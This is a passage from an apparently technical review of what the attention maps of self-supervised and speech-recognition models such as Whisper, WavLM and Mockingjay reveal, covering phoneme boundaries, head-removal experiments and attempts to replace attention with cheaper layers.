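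The best-known evidence concerns block-diagonal heads. In the two-block map of four frames scored earlier, the first two rows are identical, the last two rows are identical, and the two pairs have their weight on different frames. An algorithm that compares rows would place a boundary between frames two and three. Yang and colleagues applied this idea to real maps, treating each row as a description of its frame. They computed the similarity of every pair of rows and extracted boundaries from the resulting matrix. They compared these boundaries with the phoneme boundaries marked in TIMIT, allowing an error of 20 milliseconds.

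They scored the result with the R-value, which penalises both missed and superfluous boundaries. If $r$ is the share of true boundaries found, $p$ is the share of proposed boundaries that are correct, and $s=r/p-1$ is the surplus of proposed boundaries, then

$$R=1-\frac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{(1-r)^2+s^2}+\frac{|r-1-s|}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

usually multiplied by 100. A perfect result scores 100. Proposing a boundary at every frame would find them all and still score below zero.

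The best head scored 79.99 and came from the model whose pre-training hid three frames at a time. Heads from the models that hid six and nine frames scored 78.43 and 78.19. The same algorithm scored 76.68 on mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a compact description of the spectrum commonly used for this task. To explain the decline with longer gaps, Yang and colleagues say that a short gap usually lies within one phoneme, so the model can fill it from the rest of that phoneme, whereas a long gap can cover the whole phoneme and force the model to use more distant frames. They also point out that similar sounds have similar MFCCs even when they are far apart, while the block-diagonal heads ignore distant frames. Both observations suggest that the head has learned something about the local structure of speech.

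However, they picked one of each model's 144 heads by eye because its map looked block-diagonal. Choosing by shape is better than choosing the head with the best segmentation score, but it still shows only that such a head exists, not how well block-diagonal heads follow phonemes in general. Yeh and colleagues avoid this problem in Whisper's cross-attention by using a formula to choose the heads.

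The comparison with MFCCs has held up less well. Yang and Tang (2024), in *A Simple HMM with Self-Supervised Representations for Phone Segmentation*, tested a method from the 1980s that uses no neural network. It measures how much the Mel spectrogram (the energy in frequency bands spaced roughly as the ear spaces them) changes over 30 milliseconds, and places a boundary at each prominent peak. The method scored 82.8 on TIMIT, also with a 20-millisecond tolerance and strict counting.

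| Method | What it reads | R-value on TIMIT | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row-similarity algorithm | MFCCs | 76.7 | Yang and colleagues |
| Row-similarity algorithm | one block-diagonal attention map | 80.0 | Yang and colleagues |
| Peak detection | vectors from HuBERT, a self-supervised encoder | 68.1 | Yang and Tang |
| Peak detection | Mel spectrogram | 82.8 | Yang and Tang |
| Hidden Markov model | HuBERT vectors and Mel spectrogram | 84.4 | Yang and Tang |

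The studies tuned their methods separately, so a gap of a point or two between them is weak evidence that one method is better. Yang and colleagues had found almost no difference between MFCCs and the Mel spectrogram, so the improvement probably comes from the boundary algorithm, and a better algorithm might improve the attention map's score too. Even so, a simple measure of acoustic change now finds boundaries at least as well as attention does, which weakens the original argument that attention finds boundaries that are hard to detect from the sound. A head could produce blocks just by attending to neighbouring frames that sound alike.

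Researchers now find phoneme boundaries using the frame vectors instead of the attention maps. In *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping*, Bharadwaj, Choi and colleagues (2026) convert each vector in WavLM's last layer into a list of speech features, such as voicing and nasality, and place boundaries where the features change. The method scores 80.0 on TIMIT, and only slightly lower when trained on less than a minute of labelled speech. Without the added Mel spectrogram, it scores 78.7. Retraining all of WavLM on TIMIT's frame labels gives 89.6, but that version drops to 63.0 on a collection of 95 languages, where the feature method scores 75.1. So self-supervised models do learn a good deal about phonemes, as Yang and colleagues supposed, and researchers can extract this information without looking for a block-diagonal head.

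### Which phonemes attend to which

Vertical and global heads have no blocks to compare with phonemes, so for them Yang and colleagues use the phoneme grid introduced earlier, which they call a phoneme relation map. If $y_i$ is the phoneme label of frame $i$, the attention that frames of phoneme $m$ give to frames of phoneme $n$ comes to

$$S_h[m,n]=\mathbb{E}_u\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i:\,y_i=m}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=n}A_u[i,j]\right].$$

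Dividing this by $F[m,n]$, the share of all frame pairs in the corpus that have those two labels, and subtracting one gives the entry in the map:

$$M_h[m,n]=\frac{S_h[m,n]}{F[m,n]}-1.$$

Even attention gives 0, no attention gives −1, and three times the expected attention gives 2.

Some of the resulting maps show clear patterns. In one head, silent frames attend to silent frames and speech frames to speech frames. In another, all frames attend to silence, and in a third they all attend little to it. Some heads favour the same phoneme as the attending frame, and others favour "ch", "j", "s" and "sh" whatever the attending frame contains. Averaging each column gives a head's overall preference for a phoneme, which Yang and colleagues call focus when positive and neglect when negative. Heads with high verticality had strong focus, which supports the idea that vertical stripes mark particular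 sounds.

The averages can be misleading because they give rare phonemes as much weight as common ones. With 39 phonemes and a head in which every frame attends only to itself, the average preference would be about 1.6 for a phoneme that makes up 1 percent of all frames, and about −0.9 for silence if it makes up 20 percent. The head would appear to favor the rare phoneme and avoid silence, although phoneme identity has no effect on where it attends. Yang and colleagues noticed a related effect, in which some diagonal heads appeared to neglect every phoneme. Their study of focus and neglect concentrates on vertical and global heads.

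Shim and colleagues use a similar measure, the phoneme attention relationship. If $C_p$ is the set of frames with phoneme $p$, then for two different phonemes

$$\mathrm{PAR}_h[p,q]=\frac{T}{|C_p|\,|C_q|}\sum_{i\in C_p}\sum_{j\in C_q}A[i,j].$$

On a single recording this is exactly the measure of Yang and colleagues plus one, so even attention gives 1. The two differ for attention from a phoneme to itself. There, the formula leaves out $E_p(i)$, the unbroken run of phoneme $p$ that contains frame $i$:

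$$\mathrm{PAR}_h[p,p]=\frac{T}{|C_p|}\sum_{i\in C_p}\frac{1}{|C_p|-|E_p(i)|}\sum_{j\in C_p\setminus E_p(i)}A[i,j].$$

Shim and colleagues applied this measure to a 16-layer Conformer recogniser trained with CTC. Averaged over the lower eight layers, phonemes attended strongly to other occurrences of themselves and to related sounds: "b" and "p", "g" and "k", "s" and "z", and the three nasals to one another. Shim and colleagues call this phonetic localisation and suggest that it evens out differences in pronunciation, because each occurrence of a sound takes in information from the others. The upper layers attended mainly to nearby frames, a pattern the researchers call linguistic localisation.

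The phonetic half of this account has better support. English seldom puts "b" next to "p" or "g" next to "k", so a preference for nearby frames can't easily explain those pairs. But "b" and "p" also sound alike, as do "s" and "z", so a head that matched similar spectra without representing phonemes would favour the same pairs. Comparing the grid with one computed from the spectrogram alone would help separate the two explanations. For the linguistic half, a diagonal map shows that a frame attends to its neighbours. The name "linguistic localisation" also implies that it does so to assemble text, and the main evidence for that is that these layers are close to the output.

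### Where vertical stripes can come from

The attention formula itself gives a reason to expect two kinds of phonetic head. Shim and Sung (2022), in *Similarity and Content-based Phonetic Self Attention for Speech Recognition*, start from the fact that most implementations add a learned constant, or bias, $b$ to each query. With $q_i=W_Qx_i+b$ and $k_j=W_Kx_j$, the score becomes

$$q_i\cdot k_j=(W_Qx_i)\cdot(W_Kx_j)+b\cdot(W_Kx_j).$$

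The first term depends on both frames and can give similar frames higher scores. The second depends only on the attended frame, so it raises or lowers a whole column and produces vertical stripes. A bias on the key would add the same amount to a whole row, which the softmax would cancel. Shim and Sung found both patterns in the phoneme grids of a recogniser's heads, though they note that a single head usually mixes the two.

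They then gave each term its own parameters in the lowest six layers of a Conformer, trained the model, and switched off one term at a time. On the harder test set of LibriSpeech, a corpus of audiobook readings, the full model had a word error rate of 7.93 percent. The rate rose to 8.54 percent without the content term and 9.35 percent without the similarity term. The similarity term alone also gave more focused attention, with an average entropy of 2.02 against 2.39 for the content term alone. This is some of the best evidence for the view because it connects two patterns to two parts of a formula and measures how much each part affects accuracy.

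This view applies to a model that Shim and Sung redesigned to separate the attention term that compares frames from the bias term. The two are harder to separate in ordinary attention. Phoneme classifiers trained with and without the bias term reached 81.79 and 81.86 percent on the easier test set, which is no real difference. One likely reason is that the frame vectors share a component, which gives the comparison term its own fixed preference for certain frames. That term can then produce stripes without any bias.

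### From 53.8 to 81.7 percent

Shim and colleagues also tested whether phonetic localisation makes phonemes easier to recognise. They trained a linear classifier on the output of each layer of their recogniser to identify the phoneme in each frame. Accuracy was 53.8 percent before the first attention layer, rose to 81.7 percent at layer 8, and then fell in the upper layers, where they assume the model converts phonemes into text. Accuracy rose across the same layers in which similar sounds attend to one another, and they take this as a sign that this attention standardises the sounds.

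But each of those layers also contains two feed-forward networks and a convolution. The feed-forward networks can make a frame's existing information easier for a linear classifier to find, without adding any. The convolution brings in about 1.2 seconds of surrounding sound. Shim and colleagues answer this objection by saying that 1.2 seconds is too short to gather long-range information. That is a fair defence of their claim about attention to distant frames, but it doesn't show what caused the rise in accuracy. According to Bharadwaj and colleagues, a speech sound in TIMIT lasts 83 milliseconds on average, so the convolution spans about 15 of them, which is plenty of context for identifying the middle one.

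A model without convolutions in its layers gives a cleaner test. In the English version of TERA that Gopinath and Rodriguez studied, phoneme accuracy was 71.5 percent with all attention heads and about 39 percent with none. Attention clearly matters in this model, but the drop probably overstates its contribution because the model was never trained to work without it. The result also covers all heads together, regardless of their shape.

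### Removing heads by shape

If shape marks function, removing heads with different shapes should damage different abilities. Yang and colleagues ranked the 144 heads of each Mockingjay model separately by globalness, verticality and diagonality, then removed heads from the top of each ranking down by setting their attention to zero. At each step they measured how well the model's output could be used to reconstruct the spectrogram, classify phonemes and recognise speakers.

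Removing the 24 most diagonal heads sharply reduced performance on all three tasks. Removing vertical heads did little harm to reconstruction or phoneme classification, but it hurt speaker recognition more than removing global heads did. This makes sense because vertical heads give every frame nearly the same information, which does little to distinguish one phoneme from the next but suits a constant property such as the speaker's voice.

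Removing global heads had the least effect overall, and removing either global or vertical heads improved phoneme classification. Yang and colleagues suspect that these heads mix in distant sounds regardless of the current phoneme. They conclude that more than half of the heads can be removed without a loss in performance, but this depends on the task. Removing global heads made speaker recognition worse, much more so when the classifier classified single frames than when it classified whole utterances.

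Some global heads matter more than their faint maps suggest. Yang and colleagues also ranked heads by their largest attention weight, a common measure of importance, and found that removing the lowest-ranked heads harmed speaker recognition more than removing the most global ones. Most of the heads that made the difference clearly neglected certain phonemes. One of them avoided silence and may have helped by drawing on frames that contain more of the speaker's voice. A head that avoids a sound spreads its attention over everything else, so its map has no bright lines.

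When heads were removed in order of diagonality, phoneme accuracy began to rise again after the first 24. Yang and colleagues explain that the remaining heads were more vertical or global than diagonal, and so were hurting accuracy. Gopinath and Rodriguez saw a more extreme effect in both their English and Turkish models, where removing the top diagonal heads left vertical and global heads that pushed accuracy far below its level with no attention at all. The drop in accuracy after removing diagonal heads therefore combines the loss of what those heads supplied with interference from the remaining heads, which the diagonal heads had previously outweighed. The experiment doesn't show how much of the drop is due to each.

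Both studies found that diagonal heads matter most for classifying phonemes. These findings are not fully independent, because TERA and its predecessor, Mockingjay, both learn by reconstructing damaged spectrograms.

### Looking for Turkish vowel harmony

Comparing Turkish and English models offers a test, because theory predicts a visible difference between them. The vowel of many Turkish suffixes changes to match the vowel of the stem. For example, the genitive of *pul* (stamp) is *pulun*, but that of *el* (hand) is *elin*. English has no such rule, so Gopinath and Rodriguez expected vowels to attend to other vowels more in the Turkish model than in the English one.

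The two languages showed no clear difference. In both, phonemes attended mostly to themselves, and vowels showed no general preference for vowels. This is weak evidence against reading linguistic knowledge directly from an attention map. The results average all 12 heads of the last layer, which could hide a single head that specialised in vowel harmony. The Turkish model also has three layers and was trained on 108 hours of speech, so it may never have learned vowel harmony.

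The training language did have a large effect on how well English phonemes could be classified. When Gopinath and Rodriguez trained classifiers to name them, the model pre-trained on 100 hours of English reached 71.5 percent and the Turkish one 47.5 percent. On Turkish phonemes the two were almost level, at 49.3 and 49.9 percent. Part of the gap on English could come from the recordings, since the English model was trained on audiobooks and the Turkish one on volunteers' recordings from Common Voice. The low Turkish scores probably reflect inaccurate phoneme timings, which Gopinath and Rodriguez acknowledge. Although the two models' outputs differed this much on English, their phoneme grids looked much the same.

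### Syllables in Whisper

The clearest match between shape and function comes from Whisper, a speech recogniser in practical use. In *Uncovering Syllable Constituents in the Self-Attention-Based Speech Representations of Whisper*, Shams, Gessinger and Carson-Berndsen (2024) studied two small versions of the model, one multilingual and one English-only. They trained classifiers on each encoder layer to decide whether a sound belongs to the onset, nucleus or coda of its syllable (the "c", "a" and "t" of "cat"). Then they removed one head at a time and measured the accuracy again.

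They sorted the eight first-layer heads of each model by eye. "Temporal" heads had a clear diagonal, "phone-based" heads attended to selected frames across the recording, and one "hybrid" head in each model showed both patterns.

| Head removed from the first layer | Accuracy, multilingual model | Accuracy, English-only model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| A phone-based head | 83.0 to 87.4% | 82.1 to 89.1% |
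| A temporal head | 65.2 to 72.0% | 65.9 to 71.9% |
| The hybrid head | 45.2% | 53.9% |

In both models, removing any temporal head does more damage than removing any phone-based one, as the view predicts, because position within a syllable depends on what comes just before and after.

The hybrid heads don't fit a simple rule that more diagonal heads are more important. Shams and colleagues correlated each head's diagonality with the accuracy left after removing it. The correlation was −0.97 in both models without the hybrid heads, but including them weakened it to −0.41 in the multilingual model and −0.66 in the English-only one. The −0.97 figure leaves out the most important head and comes mainly from the gap between two clusters. Among the temporal heads alone, the more diagonal ones were, if anything, slightly less damaging to remove, though this could easily be chance with only four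 heads in one model and three in the other.

The result is also confined to the first layer. In higher layers, removing a single head never caused a drop of more than 3.5 percentage points. Shams and colleagues tested the altered vectors with classifiers trained on the intact model, so a large drop could mean either that the information is gone or that it remains in a form those classifiers can't detect. Retraining the classifiers after each removal would distinguish these cases.

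The second set of classifiers, which labelled sounds as vowel, consonant or silence, raises a different problem. Removing one phone-based head from the English-only model clearly reduced the recognition of vowels but barely affected the recognition of syllable nuclei, even though every vowel is the nucleus of a syllable. A researcher who ran only the syllable test would have concluded that this head has little to do with vowels.

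### Information that every head contains

Relation maps and correlations with phonemes both rest on the assumption that a head's connection to some property of speech is some evidence of its function. Mallat and colleagues tested a version of this assumption in 2026, using WavLM to detect synthetic speech. For each of the 12 heads in layer 7, they trained a classifier on the head's output to identify which of eight systems had generated a fake recording. Accuracy was between 76 and 82 percent for all 12 heads, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing.

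The heads differed much more in their effect on the detector. Removing any one of three heads raised its error rate by 1.2 to 1.5 percentage points, from about 5.5 percent, while removing most of the others changed it little. The two most important heads identified the generating system with 79 to 81 percent accuracy. Five others, which made some systems' output easier to detect and other systems' output harder to detect, reached 78 to 82 percent.

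## The view that regular shapes mark attention a model can do without

Attention takes a lot of computation because it compares every frame with every other. Each head in Whisper's encoder computes 2.25 million scores for each 30-second segment, and doubling the length of a recording quadruples the number of comparisons. To an engineer, a map that shows only a thin diagonal, or that looks the same for every recording, suggests that most of this computation is wasted and that a method using less of it would work.

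This view combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a model can be retrained to work without full attention, and the second is that the original model wasn't using that attention. Most published successes support only the first claim.

### From a diagonal to a feed-forward layer

The argument is clearest for a perfect diagonal. If the attention map of every head is the identity matrix, each frame receives only its own value vector. The layer joins these vectors, multiplies them by its output matrix and adds the result to its input. All of these steps are linear, so a single matrix $M$ can represent them:

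$$x_i'=x_i+Mx_i .$$

The feed-forward network that follows and the normalisation between the steps also process one frame at a time. Each frame's output therefore depends only on that frame, so the layer could skip comparing frames without changing its output.

This holds only for the exact main diagonal. Replacing a shifted diagonal would take at least a short convolution. All the heads also have to be diagonal, because even one head with wide attention can bring in distant sound.

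Real attention maps only come close to the identity. In the 12-layer recogniser of *On the Usefulness of Self-Attention for Automatic Speech Recognition with Transformers*, the top layer has an average diagonality of 0.925. If attention reaches equally far from every frame, this score corresponds to an average distance of about 5 percent of the recording, or half a second in a 10-second utterance. That is several speech sounds away, so the layer is some way from the identity.

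### Replacing the upper layers

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by training new recognisers whose upper encoder layers kept the feed-forward network but had neither attention nor $M$. They used 81 hours of read speech from the Wall Street Journal corpus and 260 hours of telephone conversations from Switchboard, whose test set includes a harder part called CallHome.

| Attention layers + feed-forward layers | Wall Street Journal, character error | Switchboard, word error | CallHome, word error |
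|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 0 | 3.5% | 9.0% | 18.1% |
| 11 + 1 | 3.4% | 9.0% | 17.8% |
| 10 + 2 | 3.6% | 8.9% | 17.6% |
| 9 + 3 | 3.8% | 9.5% | 18.5% |
| 6 + 6 | 4.2% | not tested | not tested |
| 10 + 0 | 4.0% | 9.2% | 18.4% |
| 6 + 0 | 4.2% | not tested | not tested |

On both corpora, replacing the top two layers left the error rate essentially unchanged, and replacing a third layer raised it. *When Can Self-Attention Be Replaced by Feed Forward Layers?* (2020) had already reported that upper layers could work without attention.

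Adding two feed-forward layers on top of ten attention layers lowered the character error rate from 4.0 to 3.6 percent, so the top of the encoder does useful work that doesn't require attention. But with only six attention layers, the error rate was 4.2 percent with or without six feed-forward layers on top, so those added layers contributed almost nothing.

The link to the shape of the maps is weaker. Zhang and colleagues attribute the limit of two layers to the lower diagonality of layers 9 and 10, which suggests that these layers still need distant frames. However, layer 10 scores 0.801, while layer 11, which they replaced without harm, scores 0.832 and has one head that scores only 0.710. They also suggest replacing layers 7 and 8, which score 0.843, while keeping attention in layers 9 and 10. This would test whether diagonality predicts which layers can be replaced, but they don't report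 trying it.

Alastruey and colleagues made more direct use of the maps in speech translation. They measured how far relevant contributions reached in each layer, chose a window to match, and trained a new model that computed attention only inside those windows. The new model performed almost as well as the original. This is good evidence that maps can help a designer choose a model that needs less computation, but it doesn't show whether the original model could have lost the same attention without retraining.

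### Maps that ignore the recording

If a map hardly changes between recordings, another shortcut is to store it instead of computing it. Part of the diagonal may be fixed in this way. *Speaking Clearly* (2025) removed the position information that Whisper adds to its frames and examined the mean map of a middle layer, using a recording of someone counting from one to four and back. Its measure of diagonal dominance fell from 0.031 to 0.005, and attention spread to the repeated words. This result comes from a single utterance, but it suggests that the diagonal came largely from the frames' positions, which are the same for every recording.

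Wu and colleagues built a self-supervised model in which each head's attention map is a table of numbers that the model learns during pre-training and then applies to every input. They initialised five of the 12 heads' maps as diagonals (the main diagonal and four shifted by one or two frames in either direction), one with values that increase from left to right, one with values that decrease, and five with small random numbers. They then trained classifiers on the model's output to recognise speakers and phonemes.

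| Attention | Speaker, from one frame | Phoneme, one hidden layer | Phoneme, two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed for each recording | 98.2% | 64.6% | 68.9% |
| Stored, started from observed shapes | 98.6% | 61.6% | 64.9% |
| Stored, started at random | 88.7% | 58.2% | 62.4% |
| No transformer, Mel spectrogram only | 0.3% | 52.5% | 57.7% |

Stored maps work as well as computed ones for recognising speakers, and the model needs about 20 percent less time. A voice stays the same throughout a recording, so it probably matters little which frames a head averages. On phonemes, stored maps score 3 to 4 points lower, losing a quarter to a third of the ordinary model's gain over the plain spectrogram. Although a stored diagonal can always supply the neighbouring frames, a stored vertical stripe stays in the same place wherever an "s" occurs.

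The randomly started version has the same kind of fixed tables and the same training, but it does worse on all three tests, by almost 10 points on the speaker test. The shapes that Wu and colleagues saw in the ordinary model are therefore useful to a new one, although the new model doesn't need to recompute them for each recording, at least for some tasks.

### One map for several layers

Neighbouring layers often have similar attention maps, so a model might compute one map and use it in several layers. Shim and colleagues tried this in their 16-layer Conformer recogniser. In each group of layers, the first computes its maps and the others reuse them. The layers that reuse maps don't need queries and keys, so the researchers gave them larger value matrices to keep the model about the same size.

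The best version had four groups of four layers, with eight heads instead of the original four. It lowered the word error rate from 8.4 to 8.1 percent on the harder LibriSpeech test set and left it at 3.2 percent on the easier one. The encoder ran 1.96 times as fast on 30 seconds of speech, but only 1.25 times as fast on 5 seconds, where attention is a smaller part of the computation. Training took a third less computing time.

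Two groups of eight layers raised the speed-up to 2.34 times, but with four heads the error rates rose to 8.7 and 3.6 percent. Shim and colleagues attribute the higher error rates to missing relations between phonemes. For each phoneme, they took the ten phonemes it attended to most in the lower half of the original model and measured how much of each preference the new model reproduced, counting anything above the original level as full coverage. Coverage reached 1 with smaller groups but only 0.974 with groups of eight.

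A shortfall of 2.6 percent is small, and a single configuration can't show that it caused the extra errors. Comparing where the maps are shared gives stronger evidence. Sharing one set of maps across the lowest eight layers, with groups of four above, gave an error rate of 8.6 percent on the harder test, while putting the group of eight at the top gave 8.2 percent. Both versions have the same number of heads and computed maps, so the lower layers seem to benefit more from having several different maps.

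Shim and colleagues trained every version from scratch, so their results don't show that the original layers were redundant. As groups grew larger, each layer's map also covered more of the phoneme relations, which suggests that the new models put into one map what the original had spread over several. The original layers may have been doing different things that a retrained model can combine.

### Retraining can work around almost anything

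Retraining often succeeds whether or not the new model's design follows the original model's attention maps, so success is weak evidence about which parts of those maps were idle. In *An Analysis of Linear Complexity Attention Substitutes with BEST-RQ*, Whetten, Parcollet and colleagues (2024) pre-trained speech models with four substitutes for ordinary attention, none of which compares every pair of frames. Performance stayed competitive, while memory use fell by about 20 to 60 percent on average for recordings of 20 to 80 seconds. The substitutes were general-purpose designs, not based on diagonals or stripes in an existing model's maps.

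The same caution applies to weights that look too small to matter. *Weak-Attention Suppression For Transformer Based Speech Recognition* (2020) sets weights below a changing threshold to zero, which mostly removes attention to distant frames and, in the lower layers, to silence and redundant sounds. This cut a streaming recogniser's word error rate, relative to the baseline, by 10.0 percent on the easier LibriSpeech test set and by 5.2 percent on the harder one. However, that recogniser was trained with the suppression, and a model trained without it may depend on the small weights.

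To find out what an existing model uses, someone has to take the attention away and leave everything else as it was.

### Narrowing the window in a finished model

In *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, Reid (2023) combined the encoder's attention maps across layers in the smallest Whisper model, weighting them by gradients, and found that attention during speech was highly local. Reid then let each frame attend only to the $k$ nearest frames on either side, without retraining, and read the transcripts of one clip. The original transcript ended with "while feeding even hotter wings". With $k=100$, or two seconds on either side, this became "what feeding, eating hot wings". With $k=75$ the opening words also disappeared, with $k=50$ the text broke down into repetition, and with $k=10$ there was no text.

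Whisper was already getting words wrong when the window was four seconds wide, so Reid understates the effect of narrowing it by calling it minimal. The transcripts cover only one clip and can't give an error rate, but the errors at four seconds are hard to reconcile with the idea that Whisper ignores everything outside a narrow band.

A narrow window also changes the attention weights inside it. Reid applied the mask before the softmax, so the remaining weights grow until they sum to one. In the 1,500-frame map discussed earlier, each frame gives 0.3 of its attention to itself and spreads 0.7 over the rest. With $k=100$, a frame in the middle keeps only 0.39 of its original attention, and rescaling raises its weight on itself from 0.30 to 0.76. Its output changes a great deal even though every cell the mask removed looked empty. Reid's combined map also has one clearly non-local feature,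 in which the positions after the end of the speech attend back to where the speech stopped. The mask cuts most of those links.

The best measurements come from a music model that extracts the singing voice from a song, which Benetatos, Zang and Leistikow (2025) studied in *Efficient Vocal Source Separation Through Windowed Sink Attention*. The model alternates attention over time with attention over frequency bands. For 8-second excerpts, the time maps have 801 rows and columns and show only a thin diagonal, with the weight concentrated within 5 to 10 frames, or 50 to 100 milliseconds. The frequency maps are much more spread out, so the researchers limited only the time attention to a window. They then measured the signal-to-distortion ratio, which is higher when the extracted voice is closer to the true one.

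| Frames in the window | Reach on each side | Ratio without retraining |
|---|---|---|
| All 801 | whole excerpt | 12.12 dB |
| 200 | 1 second | 11.10 dB |
| 100 | 0.5 seconds | 10.35 dB |
| 50 | 0.25 seconds | 8.71 dB |
| 20 | 0.1 seconds | 6.79 dB |
| 10 | 0.05 seconds | 5.52 dB |

The plots did not accurately show what the model used. They suggested that limiting attention to a window of 20 frames would barely change the ratio, but it fell by more than 5 decibels. Even a window of a full second on each side, at least ten times the visible band, lowered it by 1 decibel. The smallest window lowered it by 6.6 decibels, or about 4.6 times as much error relative to the voice. The cells that look empty may together hold much of the attention, as in the 1,500-frame example. The maps were also averaged over heads, so they may hide a head that attends widely.

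Benetatos and colleagues then retrained the model with the 10-frame window, and the ratio recovered to 11.17 decibels, or 92 percent of the original. This shows how far apart the two claims can be. The retrained model manages with a tiny window, but the original clearly used more than that. Even the retrained model hasn't given up distant sound entirely, because the new design adds eight attention sinks that exchange information with every frame. (The untrained test seems to have included them as well, in which case they may account for part of the initial drop.)

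The retrained model preserves the voice as well as before, but its score for keeping out other instruments fell from 41.0 to 30.1, a weakness the overall ratio doesn't show. Most of the leakage occurs where the singer is silent. This may be because a few frames of accompaniment are harder to recognise without the rest of the song for comparison, though the paper doesn't test this.

Retraining has limits too. In *WhisperKit*, Durmus, Okan and colleagues (2025) divided the 30-second input of a large Whisper model into blocks and allowed attention only within each block. They then trained the masked encoder to imitate the original. With 15-second blocks, the word error rate on the easier LibriSpeech test set rose only from 1.93 to 2.25 percent. It was 3.39 percent with 10-second blocks and 25.58 percent with 5-second blocks.

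Another version used 5-second blocks but let each block attend to the earlier ones, and it scored 2.32 percent. Words split at block edges therefore can't be the main problem, because this version has the same edges and a block still has no access to the rest of a word that continues into the next one. The encoder seems to need several seconds of earlier sound, or at least to have needed more retraining to do without it. A plot of a mostly local attention map would not have shown that the limit lay between 5 and 10 seconds.

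### Dropping frames

In *Early Attentive Sparsification Accelerates Neural Speech Transcription*, Xu, Sharify and colleagues (2025) removed whole frames from Whisper rather than narrowing the attention map. At an early encoder layer, they averaged the attention each frame received over all heads and all attending frames. They kept the highest-scoring frames and discarded the others for the rest of the calculation. Without retraining, the models could lose 40 to 60 percent of their frames, and they ran up to about 1.6 times as fast.

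Xu and colleagues required each version to keep 99 percent of the original accuracy, but when a model makes few mistakes, this still allows a large relative increase in errors. In the version of Whisper with the largest speedup, the word error rate rose from 1.67 to 2.49 percent, an increase of about half. Dropping the same share of frames one layer later gave an error rate of 1.98 percent and almost the same speed.

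Attention scores do identify frames that matter more than others. In a separate test, the researchers dropped frames after the last encoder layer, using scores from all layers. Removing 60 percent of frames by attention score gave the same model an error rate of 1.81 percent, while removing 60 percent at random gave 45.4 percent. This is some of the best evidence that a column of an attention map contains useful information about a working model.

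Random removal is easy to beat, however, because it can leave long gaps. *Stride-k Subsampling* (2026) keeps frames at regular intervals without using attention. It needs no retraining, and it made three language models that use Whisper's encoder 19.6 to 27.4 percent faster end to end, with the stronger ones keeping most of their accuracy. The paper attributes this to neighbouring frames covering overlapping stretches of sound before attention begins. Much of what Xu and colleagues could remove may therefore be redundancy in the input, which a designer could have found without an attention map.

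Some apparently useless frames serve a purpose. When Xu and colleagues removed the padding after short recordings, Whisper had trouble finding where to stop and could generate text indefinitely. The padding contains no speech, but the model evidently uses it to detect the end of speech.

### Where replacement begins to fail

Shkolnikov (2026), in *Learnable Pulse Accumulation for On-Device Speech Recognition*, started with a 12-layer wav2vec 2.0 model already trained with CTC and replaced its layers in stages. Each new layer uses a learned set of windows instead of queries and keys. The positions of some windows depend on the sound, others repeat at regular intervals, and the rest stay at learned positions. Each frame receives averages from the windows that contain it. Shkolnikov first measured how closely a new layer could imitate each original one, then replaced the layers from easiest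 to hardest to imitate, retraining after each step.

The word error rate rose from 3.34 percent to 4.25 percent with one layer replaced, 5.64 with six, 9.35 with eight, 14.19 with nine and 28.02 with ten. Shkolnikov calls this the depth wall. With eight layers replaced, the model processed two minutes of audio 3.27 times as fast, but a 10-second recording only 1.07 times as fast. The error rate also depended heavily on the training method, and a simpler procedure gave an estimated 58 percent with the same eight layers replaced.

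The top two layers were the hardest to imitate, yet Zhang and colleagues could replace those layers without losing accuracy. Shkolnikov suggests that the upper layers of wav2vec 2.0 do linguistic work that depends on matching frames by content across the whole recording, which averages over windows can't reproduce. This is plausible because the models differ in design. The recogniser of Zhang and colleagues has a six-layer decoder with its own attention, which can work out the text, while a CTC model has to finish that work in the encoder. Zhang and colleagues also trained their models from scratch, so the lower layers could adapt to the replacements from the beginning.

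The evidence for the linguistic explanation is limited. Shkolnikov tested it on SepFormer, a model that removes noise from speech and produces no text. All 16 of the attention layers that work within short chunks could be removed without performance collapsing. But the model kept another 16 that connect the chunks, and it improved the signal by only 6.82 decibels, compared with 11.34 for a version with all its attention layers and the same amount of training. In the recogniser, the layers that were hardest to remove were also removed last, so the sharp rise in errors could reflect either which layers were removed or how many.

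Both probably matter, judging by *Six Layers Less* (Aagaard and Detlefsen, 2026), which removed entire layers, including the feed-forward networks, from the 32-layer encoder of a large Whisper model. Removing a single layer often made little difference, although losing the first or last was catastrophic. Removing the six least important layers together raised the average word error rate across four languages from 18.2 to 21.9 percent, and brief retraining lowered it to 20.1 percent. These figures may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose which layers to remove using the same test recordings.

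All six layers came from the lower half of the encoder, but not every set of lower layers could be removed safely. Removing six layers chosen at random from roughly the same region raised the error rate by between 5 and 471 percentage points across fifty trials. After the six least harmful layers were removed, removing even the most expendable seventh made the damage 2.6 times as large. Whether Whisper can do without a layer therefore depends on which other layers remain, so an attention map of that layer alone cannot show whether it is expendable.

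## The view that attention weights misstate what passes between frames

The singing-voice experiment of Benetatos and colleagues shows that a model can depend on parts of an attention map that look empty. Thinly spread weights may explain that case, but some researchers object to plotting the weights at all. They argue that a weight is only one factor in a product, so a reader who sees only the weight can misjudge where a frame gets its information and how much it receives.

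### A weight of 0.9 that contributes less than a weight of 0.1

Each frame receives the value vectors of other frames, multiplied by the attention weights. Suppose a frame gives a weight of 0.9 to frame A and 0.1 to frame B, whose value vectors are (0, 0.1) and (0, 4). Frame A then supplies (0, 0.09) and frame B supplies (0, 0.4). The attention map makes A look nine times as important as B, but B supplies 82 percent of the total. A model can easily learn such a pattern because separate matrices produce the keys, which affect the weights, and the values, which the weights multiply.

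The layer then adds this result to the frame's own vector through a shortcut known as a residual connection. If the frame's own vector is (2, 0), the output is (2, 0.49). Of the combined length of the vectors added, 80 percent comes from the frame itself, 16 percent from B and 4 percent from A. The map doesn't show the shortcut, and each row sums to one whether attention transforms the frame or barely changes it.

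Above the first layer, a frame no longer represents only its own piece of sound. Suppose frame 2 attends only to frame 3 in the first layer, and frame 1 attends only to frame 2 in the second. The second layer's attention map shows zero weight from frame 1 to frame 3, yet frame 1 receives information about frame 3 through frame 2.

### The dispute in text models

Researchers studying text classifiers were the first to debate whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Most of these classifiers were recurrent networks, which read a text in order, with a single attention layer on top. Jain and Wallace (2019) proposed two tests in *Attention is not Explanation*. If attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

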